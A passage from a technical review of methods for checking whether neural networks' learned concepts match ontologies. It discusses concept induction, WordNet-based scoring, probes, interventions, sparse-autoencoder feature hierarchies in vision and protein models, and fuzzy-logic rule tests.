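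If the train has a passenger car, the second bracket also requires a reinforced car, which makes it a war train. If it has no passenger car, the first bracket also rules out freight wagons, which leaves an empty train. The original ontology defines type A as a war train or an empty train, so the two definitions are equivalent. A reasoner can prove this, whereas a comparison of the wording would have reported a mismatch.

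In the first of these experiments, the learned theories matched the networks' answers on 98.7% to 99.7% of the pictures. With the wagon concepts, agreement was 94.6% to 98.2%. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the theories are faithful to what the networks represent. But the networks were about 99% accurate, so any correct description of the three types would agree with them about 99% of the time, even one written without looking inside a network. Pictures that the network gets wrong would make a better test, because a faithful theory should reproduce the mistakes.

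### Concept induction

Starting from a neuron avoids having to decide in advance which concepts to look for. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, do this with concept induction, a method from description logic. It takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and an ontology K, and searches for a class expression E such that:

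K implies E(p) for every p in P, and K does not imply E(q) for any q in N

For a neuron, P contains the pictures that activate it strongly and N contains those that hardly activate it. A class expression can be a single class, such as "cross walk", or a combination, such as "mountain and bushes". If no expression separates the two sets perfectly, the program returns the best approximations.

Dalal and colleagues applied this to a ResNet50V2 network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and skyscraper. The network classified 86% of its validation pictures correctly. They examined the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer. A picture was a positive example for a neuron if it produced at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation, and a negative example if it produced at most 20%. The ontology was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.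 People had already listed the objects in each picture, and a program linked each object to the class with exactly the same name.

The score for an expression is its coverage, the share of examples that fall on the correct side:

coverage = (positives that E covers + negatives that E does not cover) / (all examples)

Coverage was nearly useless for telling good labels from bad ones, since every neuron's label scored at least 0.96. The scores were probably this high because negative examples far outnumbered positive ones. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, an expression that covers nothing scores 0.99.

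The researchers therefore tested each label on new pictures. They searched Google Images for the label, ran up to about 200 pictures through the network and counted how many activated the neuron. They confirmed the label if at least 80% did. The table compares five neurons.

| Neuron | Label | Coverage | Pictures of the label that activate it | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
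| 1 | cross walk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 57 | shower stall, screen door | 0.999 | 98.5% | 31.7% |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 20 | fire hydrant | 0.990 | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| 60 | paper towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Of the 64 neurons, 14 did not respond to any picture and 20 had a confirmed label. Dalal and colleagues then used pictures they had held back to test whether each of the 20 responded more strongly to pictures of what its label named than to other pictures. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the activations and compares the ranks of the two groups. The difference was significant (p < 0.05) for 19 of the 20 neurons, and p was below 0.00001 for 17 of them. The neuron without a significant difference was labeled "building".

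### What a confirmed label means

A significant difference shows that a neuron responds more to crosswalks than to other things on average, but it may still respond to many other things. In the final test, neuron 1 responded to 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures and to about 193 of 666 others. So when it is active, the picture came from the crosswalk search only about 18% of the time. (Some of the other pictures may show crosswalks too, since several of the searches were for things found on roads.)

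The test for confirmation doesn't use the other pictures. Neuron 43 responds to 85% of them, so almost any label would have passed. The counts of activating pictures also seem to include any activation above zero, although the study's tables define "activate" as reaching at least 80% of the neuron's maximum. For neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", 56% of the other pictures count as activating, yet their median activation is 0.33, compared with 4.42 for skyscrapers.

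The study compares concept induction with two other ways of naming neurons, and the names conflict for some neurons. One method, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP to choose among 20,000 common English words. The other gives GPT-4 lists of the objects in the positive and negative pictures. For neuron 18, concept induction gave "slope", CLIP-Dissect gave "dining" and GPT-4 gave "outdoor scenery". All three labels passed both tests. This neuron responds to about 70% of all pictures, so a label that describes only part of what activates it can easily reach 80%.

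Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best. It produced the most distinct confirmed labels (19, compared with 14 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect), but GPT-4 had confirmed labels for the most neurons (27). The large ontology seems to have contributed little to the labels, since nearly all of them name ordinary objects or pairs of objects. A label from higher in the hierarchy, such as "plumbing fixture", would have tested whether the network groups objects as the ontology does.

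Linear probes trained on all 64 neurons in the layer together detected concepts that the individual neurons had missed. Neuron 20 responded to only 5.7% of the fire hydrant pictures, but a probe on the whole layer recognized fire hydrants with 92.5% accuracy. Across 69 concepts, such probes averaged 91.5%. A concept can therefore be present in a layer without having a neuron of its own. But this network learned to recognize scenes, so the fire hydrant probe may be detecting the streets where hydrants stand.

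### A flat ontology for sound

In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) extended concept induction to sound. They trained one small network to recognize five music genres, with 94% accuracy, and another to recognize five instruments, with 81% accuracy. The input was 57 measurements of each three-second clip, such as its tempo and average energy.

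Sound clips have no visible objects to tag, so the tags were based on eight of the measurements. For example, a clip was tagged "loud" if its average energy was in the top quarter of the training clips, "soft" if it was in the bottom quarter, and neither otherwise. The ontology consisted of the clips and these tags, with no is-a relations between tags. It was closed-world, so a clip without the tag "loud" counted as not loud.

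Each network had 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. In the genre network, 9 neurons had a confirmed description, such as "noisy and soft", and 7 of these passed the significance test. In the instrument network, 10 neurons had a confirmed description and 9 of these passed. The genre network's test clips came from a different music collection, which makes its results more convincing.

The confirmation step is weak, though. A description was confirmed if its neuron activated for at least half of the matching clips, and each percentage was calculated from only ten clips. A neuron with a true activation rate of 30% would still activate for at least five of ten clips about 15% of the time. The tags also come from the same measurements that the network receives as input. A neuron that responds to "loud" may just be passing on the energy measurement, so finding it doesn't show that the network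 has learned a concept that wasn't already in its input.

Das and Hitzler compare their success rates of 22% and 28% with 30% in Dalal and colleagues' study and 45% in another study of images. The comparison means little because the thresholds differ too much. Because the ontology was flat, the results can't show whether the network organizes its concepts in any particular way.

### Scoring neurons with WordNet

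Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, do use the relations between concepts. They worked with three networks that classify scenes, and with the Broden dataset, in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object. For every picture, the pixels showing a concept form its mask, L. The places where a neuron is strongly active form a second mask, M. The method also works for directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Two scores measure how well the masks match, with pixels counted over all pictures:

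overlap = |M and L| / |M or L|

recall = |M and L| / |L|

Overlap is high only if the neuron responds to the concept and to little else. Recall is high if the neuron responds to most of the concept's pixels, even if it also responds to other things, so recall suits neurons that respond to several unrelated things. For one neuron in a ResNet-18 network, the best concept by overlap was "house", at only 0.098, while the best by recall was "bandstand", at 0.63.

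Broden has masks for cats and dogs but none for "animal", so Massidda and Bacciu build masks for broader concepts like this by joining the masks of all the concepts below them in WordNet. This raised the number of concepts they could look for from 672 to 1,177. For one of the networks, more than half of the concepts that matched a neuron by overlap had masks built this way.

However, the is-a relation in these results comes from WordNet. Suppose the pictures contain 100 cat pixels and 300 dog pixels, so the animal mask has 400. A neuron that responds only to 80 of the cat pixels has an overlap of 0.8 with "cat" and 0.2 with "animal". In one of their analyses, Massidda and Bacciu count anything above 0.04 as a match, so this neuron would also match "animal", even though it doesn't respond to dogs. Comparing its scores for "cat" and "dog" would show that it responds to only one of them.

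### Whether the network uses a concept

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the network. If the probe is powerful enough, it may learn the concept from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in a vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict the labels from a language model's activations. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. The difference from the real task is the probe's selectivity:

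selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found that probes with a hidden layer predicted arbitrary labels almost as accurately as parts of speech, while linear probes were much less accurate on the arbitrary labels.

In a random-network baseline, like the comparison with an untrained CLIP model, the researcher trains the same probe on an untrained network to see how much of the accuracy comes from the input and the architecture.

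In a hypothetical example, a team trains a probe for "animal" on one layer of a network that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. Six of the ten classes are animals, so always answering "animal" would be right 60% of the time. For the control task, the team picks six classes at random, say frog, ship, cat, truck, deer and airplane, and trains the probe to detect that group.

| Probe detects | Network | Accuracy |
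|---|---|---|
| Animals | Trained | 97% |
| Six arbitrary classes | Trained | 91% |
| Animals | Untrained | 78% |

Training the network raised the probe's score for detecting animals by 19 points. But selectivity is only 6 points, so most of the probe's success could come from recognizing the ten classes and memorizing which of them are animals. A score of 65% on the arbitrary group would have made a much stronger case that the layer itself separates animals from vehicles.

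Neither control shows whether later layers use the information. For that, researchers have to change something and watch the effect. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, distinguishes two kinds of intervention. Changing the input and measuring a neuron shows what the neuron responds to, while changing the neuron and measuring the output shows what depends on it. In the example, the team could remove the probe's direction w, a vector of length 1, from each activation vector z:

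z′ = z − (z · w) w

Suppose removing the direction w makes the network mistake 9% of animals for vehicles instead of 1%, while removing other directions of similar importance changes nothing. The network would then be using something along w, though it might be something that goes with animals in the pictures, such as fur or the absence of sky. If the error rate stayed at 1%, the network either doesn't use the information along w or has another copy of it elsewhere.

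Experiments that change a network's activations suggest that directions in activation space often matter more than individual neurons. In *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), raising the activation of one neuron associated with a visual concept hardly changed the probability of the correct class. Changing the activations along a vector for the concept raised that probability by about 20%, while a comparison change had almost no effect.

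De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2023), in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception*, use their mapping networks for the same purpose. They change what a network perceives about a chosen concept and observe how it responds, on synthetic pictures and on ImageNet. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) edits the activations to match concept values supplied by a user. In one case, a network had misclassified a grizzly bear as an otter, and correcting several concepts changed the classification to grizzly bear. In another, the network had classified a grizzly bear correctly, and editing the concepts changed the classification to polar bear. These edits show that the output can depend on the activations a probe reads. But real pictures might never produce the edited activations, so the network's response to them is weaker evidence about ordinary pictures.

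Massidda and Bacciu found 27 neurons in AlexNet that matched six kinds of clothing in WordNet, and removed them as a group. The network's top-five accuracy fell by 8 percentage points for clothing stores, 6 for gift shops and 5 for dressing rooms, and hardly changed for most other scenes. Removing only the "jersey" neurons lowered accuracy by 5 points for clothing stores and also affected unrelated scenes such as castles. So the clothing neurons seem to matter for recognizing places with clothes. But the smaller loss for clothing stores in the jersey test may come from removing fewer neurons, and removing 27 neurons at random would have been a better control.

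### From "cat" and "animal" to "every cat is an animal"

Suppose a team has found both "cat" and "animal" in a network, with accurate probes and interventions showing that the network uses them. It still hasn't shown that the network treats every cat as an animal. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, an animal probe with 97% accuracy makes 300 errors. There are 1,000 cats, so all 300 errors could be cats, and the probe would then deny that 30% of cats are animals. The team has to look at both probes on the same pictures:

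violation rate = (pictures where "cat" is yes and "animal" is no) / (pictures where "cat" is yes)

A rate of zero applies only to the pictures tested. A linear probe classifies vectors as positive on one side of a flat boundary. For linear probes, the zero rate can extend to every possible activation vector only if the two boundaries are parallel and their positive sides face the same way, because otherwise neither positive side lies entirely inside the other. Suppose the cat probe is positive when z₁ > 1 and the animal probe when z₁ + z₂ > 1. The vector (2, −3) is then classified as a cat but not as an animal. The probes can't show whether any picture produces such a vector.

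The relation may also come from the team's own labels. To train the animal probe, someone had to label every cat picture as an animal, just as Massidda and Bacciu included the cat pixels in the animal mask. The team can avoid this by training the animal probe without cats and then testing it on cats. If the probe classifies them as animals, the network itself must represent cats in some way like other animals.

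Evidence that a network represents two concepts as similar doesn't show that it has learned an is-a relation between them, which is a stronger claim. One test is to count violations, where the probe for the narrower concept fires and the probe for the broader one doesn't. But ships are on water in most photographs, so probes for "ship" and "water" would also show few violations, although a ship in dry dock is still a ship. A low violation rate therefore doesn't distinguish a rule that holds by definition from a regularity in the pictures. Tests of other logical rules on probe outputs have the same problem.

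Interventions could at least test the direction of the relation. If the network represents cats as a kind of animal, strengthening "cat" in its activations should strengthen "animal", and weakening "animal" should weaken "cat". Strengthening "animal" shouldn't strengthen "cat" much. Massidda and Bacciu measured something similar between two layers of ResNet-18 by counting how often one concept's direction strengthened another's. "Vertebrate" strengthened "animal" in 86% of the places that showed an animal, and "animal" strengthened "placental mammal" in 71% of the places that showed one. The average for randomly chosen concepts was 50%, so the links between related concepts are real. But they run both up and down the hierarchy, as one would expect if the network had learned only that the concepts are related.

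## Whether features found without labels form a sensible hierarchy

A probe can only find concepts that a researcher has thought of and labelled, so probing for animals and vehicles won't reveal that a network groups horses with trucks by the open sky behind them. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because they learn features from the activations alone. Researchers can then compare the relations between these features with those in an ontology.

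### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, with one number for each feature. The decoder has a direction d for each feature and adds the directions up to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₘ(x) dₘ

Here b is a constant vector and m is the number of features, also known as the dictionary size. Training adjusts both parts to make this loss small:

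loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The penalty S is larger when more features are active, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A common variant, TopK, drops this penalty and instead keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. One such autoencoder for CLIP turns 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which 64 are active for any one picture.

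Autoencoders are given many features because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction. If only a few concepts apply to each picture, an autoencoder that uses few features at a time may recover those directions. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The basic training procedure doesn't use a hierarchy, so any hierarchy among the features must come from the activations or from side effects of the training.

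### What a hierarchy of features should satisfy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) lists seven requirements for judging hierarchies of features found without labels when there is no reference ontology. In each requirement, the parent is the more general feature and the child is the more specific one.

- Interpretability: a person can understand what each feature stands for.
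- Hierarchical abstractness: the child is more specific than its parent.
- Sibling similarity: the children of one parent resemble each other.
- Activation implication: when the child is active, so is the parent.
- Activation dominance: when both are active, the parent is usually at least as strongly active as the child.
- Frequent refinement: when the parent is active, at least one of its children usually is too.
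- Conditional correlation: among inputs that activate a child, the parent's activation rises with the child's.

Activation implication comes closest to the is-a relation. For a parent p and a child c, the score is:

activation implication = (inputs where p and c are both active) / (inputs where c is active)

Suppose a "tennis racket" feature is active on 200 pictures, and a "tennis" feature is active on 150 of those. The score for "tennis" as the parent is 150/200, or 0.75. If "tennis" is active on 1,000 pictures in all, the score for "tennis racket" as the parent is 150/1,000, or 0.15. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure can show which of two features is more general. But a score of 0.75 means little unless the parent is fairly rare, because a feature active on three-quarters of all pictures would score about 0.75 as the parent of almost anything.

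The parent-child link in these requirements is looser than the is-a relation. Grandien and colleagues accept "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis", although a racket isn't a kind of tennis. A hierarchy could therefore meet all seven requirements and still contradict an ontology.

A feature's specificity can be measured as the average similarity between the pictures that activate it, with more weight given to those that activate it strongly. Pictures of tennis rackets, for example, should resemble each other more than pictures of tennis in general do. A test of this measure used ImageNet, whose class hierarchy is known, and treated each class as a feature that is active on exactly the pictures in that class. By this measure, the child class was more specific than its parent in 94% of cases. The average similarity between siblings was 0.86.

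This check supports the measures, but it does not test the hierarchies that autoencoders learn. It is also rather easy to pass, because any parent made by joining several classes contains more varied pictures than most of those classes do. A tree that grouped ImageNet classes at random would therefore probably do well on abstractness too. Sibling similarity should be better at detecting a random tree, but its score would need to be compared with the score of a shuffled tree.

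### Six autoencoders on the same activations

Grandien and colleagues compared six types of autoencoder on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images without text) and Gemma-4 (a language model that also accepts images). For CLIP and DINOv2, they built the hierarchies from 500,000 images and evaluated them on another 500,000. They linked a child feature to a parent if a version of activation implication, weighted by how strongly the child was active, reached 0.9. They also removed very small groups, as well as any parent with more than about 300 children, because such parents are often active on nearly everything.

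One type, H-SAE, has a hierarchy built into its design, so it didn't need this step. The two Matryoshka types encourage a hierarchy during training. One must rebuild the activations from its first 96 features alone, then its first 288, and so on up to the full set. The other must rebuild them from the 64 strongest features, then the 128 strongest, and so on. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP.

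| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE (groups with different sparsity penalties) | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE (rebuilds the vector one feature at a time) | 0 | none | 0 |

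Most of the hierarchies have only two levels. WordNet needs several more to get from a breed of dog up to "animal", so these graphs have little to compare with its upper levels. The exception is the Matryoshka autoencoder with nested sparsity, which has about a third of its features at the third level or deeper. Even in that autoencoder, features became clearly more specific only between the first level and the second. About 1,700 of its features also had a sibling that was active on largely the same pictures, so some of the apparent detail may come from near-duplicates.

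The differences between the rows are a serious problem for verification. All six autoencoders received activations from the same CLIP model, yet their hierarchies range from no features to more than 6,000. The autoencoder types differed in much the same way on DINOv2 and Gemma-4. Grandien and colleagues conclude that how the autoencoder is trained matters more than which network the activations come from, provided the network's representations contain enough information. A team that compares one of these hierarchies with an ontology is therefore testing the autoencoder at least as much as the network.

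### An imposed hierarchy

H-SAE comes from Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each general feature has a small autoencoder of its own, which runs only when the general feature is active. The design follows earlier findings that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a refinement:

corgi = dog + (corgi, given dog)

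In a hierarchical sparse autoencoder (H-SAE), a child feature can never be active without its parent, whatever the two features mean. Muchane and colleagues trained an H-SAE on a billion activation vectors from the language model Gemma 2-2B as it processed Wikipedia text. They report that the H-SAE learned a meaningful hierarchy and reconstructed the activations better than a standard autoencoder. In their main example, a feature for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and marriage.

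Grandien and colleagues got the opposite result on pictures. The H-SAE hierarchy had 361 parents with 16 children each, and the parents were nearly always more specific than their children. One parent sensibly grouped kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to it, and the pictures that most activated one of them had nothing obvious in common.

The two results may both be right, since one concerns text and the other pictures. They also rest on different evidence. A well-chosen example like marriage shows that H-SAE can learn a sensible family of features, but not how many of its families are sensible. A perfect score on activation implication isn't evidence of a sensible hierarchy when the design guarantees that score. The marriage family would also fail a strict is-a test, because a divorce isn't a kind of marriage.

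### Absorption

Autoencoders are trained to use few active features at a time, so even a well-organized network can yield features that seem to break the is-a relation. Suppose a network represents a dog of no particular breed as (3, 0) and a corgi as (3, 1). An autoencoder could learn a "dog" feature along (1, 0) and a second feature along (0, 1) for what distinguishes corgis, in which case every corgi needs two active features. If it instead learns a "corgi" feature along (3, 1), every corgi needs only that one, and the "dog" feature can stay inactive even though a corgi is a dog.

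The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, so the "corgi" feature absorbs the "dog" feature's contribution, and the "dog" feature doesn't activate on corgis. Activation implication from "corgi" to "dog" is then zero, and a team checking the rule "every corgi is a dog" would count every corgi as a violation. The team would probably blame the network, even though the network's own vectors represent a corgi as a dog with something added.

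In hard absorption, the parent feature switches off when its child is active. Grandien and colleagues also found a soft form, in which both features are active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The correlation between a parent and its strongest child was positive on average for every type of autoencoder, but negative in a substantial number of each type's families. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but still showed the soft form. Grandien and colleagues suggest that solving the problem may require giving up some sparsity.

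The method of building the hierarchies hides much of the hard absorption. Since a link needs a score of 0.9, a "corgi" feature that fully absorbs "dog" never becomes a child of the "dog" feature. Absorption may therefore be part of the reason the hierarchies are so shallow.

### Angels under birds, billiards under "pool"

Some of the learned families are still easy to recognize. In one, from the Matryoshka autoencoder with nested sparsity on CLIP, a feature for birds has children for various kinds of bird. Chickens form their own family below it, with roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also fall under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers.

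In another family, a feature for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Billiard tables and swimming pools don't look much alike, but captions for both contain the word "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute this family to CLIP's training on text.

An ontology with separate entries for the meanings of "pool" would reveal that the network had grouped them together, and any ontology that separates angels from birds would reveal that grouping too. Whether either grouping is a fault depends on the task. Grouping angels with birds would be a problem for a network that counts birds in photographs of churches, but it hardly matters for most other uses. Grandien and colleagues' scores probably wouldn't detect it, because they measure similarity using the network's own image representations. If CLIP places angels near birds, angels count as suitable siblings for birds.

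Other families make little sense. A program labelled one parent feature "asheville", after the American city, although the feature responded mainly to birds flying against open sky. Its children included plants and pictures of the moon. This looks like the grouping by background that Keser and colleagues worried about. In another family, labelled "moroccan", several children responded to placeholder images.

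### Scoring features against WordNet

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, did use a reference ontology. They trained autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2 with ImageNet pictures and noted which of the 1,000 classes activated each feature. They then looked up the lowest common ancestor of those classes in WordNet and computed:

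coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (all classes under their lowest common ancestor)

On CIFAR-10, a feature that responds to cats, dogs and horses would have "mammal" as its lowest common ancestor. Deer are the fourth mammal class, so coverage is 3/4. If a feature responds to all four mammals and also to trucks, its lowest common ancestor is the top of the hierarchy, which includes all ten classes, and coverage falls to 5/10.

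| Directions tested | Number | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of DINOv2 | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Autoencoder features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

The autoencoder features did far better than an equal number of random vectors, so luck can't explain the matches. But the matching features make up only about 0.1% of all features, though the share was higher in later layers. In layer 36, 90 features (about 0.7% of the layer) had full coverage of a concept that spans several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays.

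Olson and colleagues point out two flaws in the measure. A feature that responds to a single class automatically scores 1, so some of the 479 could respond to only one class and be no evidence of higher concepts. The measure also heavily penalizes a feature for including one odd class, as with the trucks above. They therefore read coverage together with height, the average number of steps from a feature's classes up to their common ancestor, which is zero for a feature with a single class.

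The result shows that some features pick out the same groups of classes as WordNet, but not that those features form a hierarchy. A feature for whales could match WordNet perfectly even if DINOv2 had no feature for mammals, or had one that didn't activate on whales.

### Protein features and expert annotations

Biologists' detailed annotations of proteins and genes give researchers another reference for testing features. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a language model trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They expanded the 320 neurons of each layer into 10,240 features and compared these with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. The concepts include binding sites and domains, which are sections of a protein with a recognizable structure or function.

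They scored each match by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall on amino acids with the annotation. Recall would normally be the share of annotated amino acids that activate the feature, but this penalizes features that respond to one part of a large domain. For example, one feature responded to just two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1.

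With 10,240 features and 433 concepts, each layer has more than 4 million possible pairs, so some will match by luck. Simon and Zou picked the pairs with an F1 above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and counted only those that also passed on another 25,000. They repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

The best layer had 2,548 matching features, compared with at most 46 matching neurons in any layer. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and the neurons up to 15. In the shuffled model, no features matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, although hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. This is strong evidence that the Swiss-Prot matches depend on what ESM-2 learned.

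*InterPLM* also reports a small example of hierarchy. Three features with similar directions all responded to a barrel-shaped structure found in certain receptor proteins. One responded almost exclusively to that structure, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two also responded to barrels in other proteins and scored 0.793 and 0.611. The general features stay active on the specific cases, as activation implication requires, but three features are only an illustration.

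Fewer than 20% of the features across all layers matched any Swiss-Prot concept. Some of the rest may represent things that biologists haven't annotated, and a few apparent errors were due to labels missing from the database. Language models can describe the remaining features, and *InterPLM* tests these descriptions by having Claude use them to predict how strongly new proteins activate each feature. The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 labelled all 16,384 features of a larger protein model, but this isn't in itself evidence that they are all meaningful, because a language model can produce a description for almost any set of examples.

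### Gene Ontology terms

The Gene Ontology is a large hierarchy of terms for what genes and proteins do. *RumiFold* (2026) presents a language model that predicts how proteins fold and what they do, and compares the model's features with Swiss-Prot annotations that include Gene Ontology terms. An annotation matched 13.7% of the features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The figure was already 13.6% before the model was trained on the Gene Ontology, so that training doesn't explain the matches. Most matching features detect a particular protein family or domain.

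Features can easily lose their independence from the ontology used to test them. *ProtSAE* (2025) adds semantic guidance to the training of a protein autoencoder and evaluates the features on Gene Ontology terms. To the extent that this guidance comes from the same annotations as the test, agreement shows that the training worked but is weaker evidence of what the protein model had learned by itself.

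*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells each. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with a known group of genes from the Gene Ontology or four other databases.

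For instance, suppose 100 of 20,000 genes belong to some pathway. Twenty genes picked at random would include 0.1 of them on average, and the chance of including five or more, which Fisher's exact test computes, is less than one in ten million. Because there are so many features and gene groups, Kendiukhov also limited the expected share of reported matches due to chance (the false discovery rate) to 5%. Geneformer had 336,067 matches, so roughly 17,000 of them could still be due to chance.

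In Geneformer, 52.4% of features had at least one match, and in scGPT, 31.0% did. These figures can't be compared with the 13.7% for *RumiFold* because the tests differ. Here, a single significant overlap counted as a match, and a feature can overlap with a gene group without detecting it well. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) applies stricter criteria. It uses a false discovery rate of 0.1%, requires a feature to be active in at least 5% of the sequences of interest, and discards features that mostly respond near the cut ends of a sequence.

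Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer uses the features. Across 50 well-annotated features, switching off a feature in one layer changed the model's output more for the genes in that feature's annotation than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36.

Kendiukhov also tested whether the features capture how genes regulate one another. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off. Using data from experiments that suppressed individual genes, Kendiukhov checked whether the features responded specifically to each factor's known targets. They did for 3 of 48 factors, and for 5 of 48 when the autoencoder's training data covered several tissues. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes belong together but very little about which genes control which.

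Genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so a model can learn these groups from co-occurrence alone, much as an image-text model can learn that ships go with water. Matching features with ontology terms one at a time can't reveal whether this has happened. A better test would take features that match a Gene Ontology term and its parent, and measure how strongly the activation of each implies the activation of the other.

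### No single correct set of features

Judging a network's hierarchy from an autoencoder's features also assumes that the autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this assumption on the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). A canonical set of features would be unique, complete and atomic (no feature could be broken down into simpler ones).

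One test of completeness was to add features from a larger autoencoder, one at a time, to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some features helped the smaller autoencoder rebuild the activations more accurately, which showed that they carried information it had lacked. Others made it less accurate because they repeated information it already had. In one comparison, 657 of the larger autoencoder's 1,536 features had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

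Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given only the descriptions of such parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The splits were approximate, since the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variation in the directions.

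The reason is again sparsity. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger autoencoder can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one of them. An ontology would list "blue square" under both "blue thing" and "square thing". The larger autoencoder has features for all nine specific concepts but for neither parent, although both autoencoders were trained on the same network.

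A missing concept is weak evidence about the network. If a team finds "corgi" and "greyhound" but no "dog", the dictionary may be too large to have a separate feature for dogs, or absorption may have reduced "dog" to a feature for the remaining breeds. If it finds "dog" but no breeds, the dictionary may be too small. Grandien and colleagues found that the sizes of their hierarchies hardly changed when they retrained the same type of autoencoder, but the features may still have differed each time. They also used a single dictionary size for almost all of the comparison.

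Leask and colleagues recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is good advice for finding a useful feature, but in verification a team could keep trying sizes until the hierarchy agreed with the ontology. It would be safer to fix the sizes and types in advance and report how many of the autoencoders show each mismatch. A grouping such as billiards with swimming pools deserves more attention if it appears in most of them, and the team can then look for it directly in CLIP's original vectors.

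Positive findings depend less on the choice of autoencoder. If a feature responds only to whales on new pictures, and neither random directions nor an untrained network produces such a feature, then the network's activations separate whales from other things, even if another autoencoder lacks the feature. The findings of Leask and colleagues come from two fairly small language models and don't cover the largest autoencoders, so we still need to measure how much the features of image networks vary with dictionary size.

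## Testing logical rules on concepts read from a network

An is-a link, such as "every cat is an animal", relates two concepts that apply to the same thing. Much of what people know about a scene takes other forms, such as "a visible eye or leg usually belongs to a person". A leg isn't a kind of person, so a class hierarchy can't express this rule. The rule matters for safety because a pedestrian detector that breaks it may be missing someone half hidden behind a parked car. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested this rule on two object detectors.

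### From a rule to a truth value

The detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, draw boxes around the objects in a photograph. They have an output for "person" but none for "leg". Schwalbe and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained probes on their activations for five body parts: eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. Each probe produces a mask, which gives every position in the picture a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the activations there indicate the body part. The researchers also turned the detector's boxes into a mask by giving each pixel inside a box the box's confidence score. The rule then applies to each pixel p:

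IsBodyPart(p) → IsPerson(p)

In ordinary logic, "if a then b" is false only when a is true and b is false. Fuzzy logic also allows values between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so a pixel can score 0.9 for "body part" and 0.2 for "person". Versions of fuzzy logic differ in how they combine such values.

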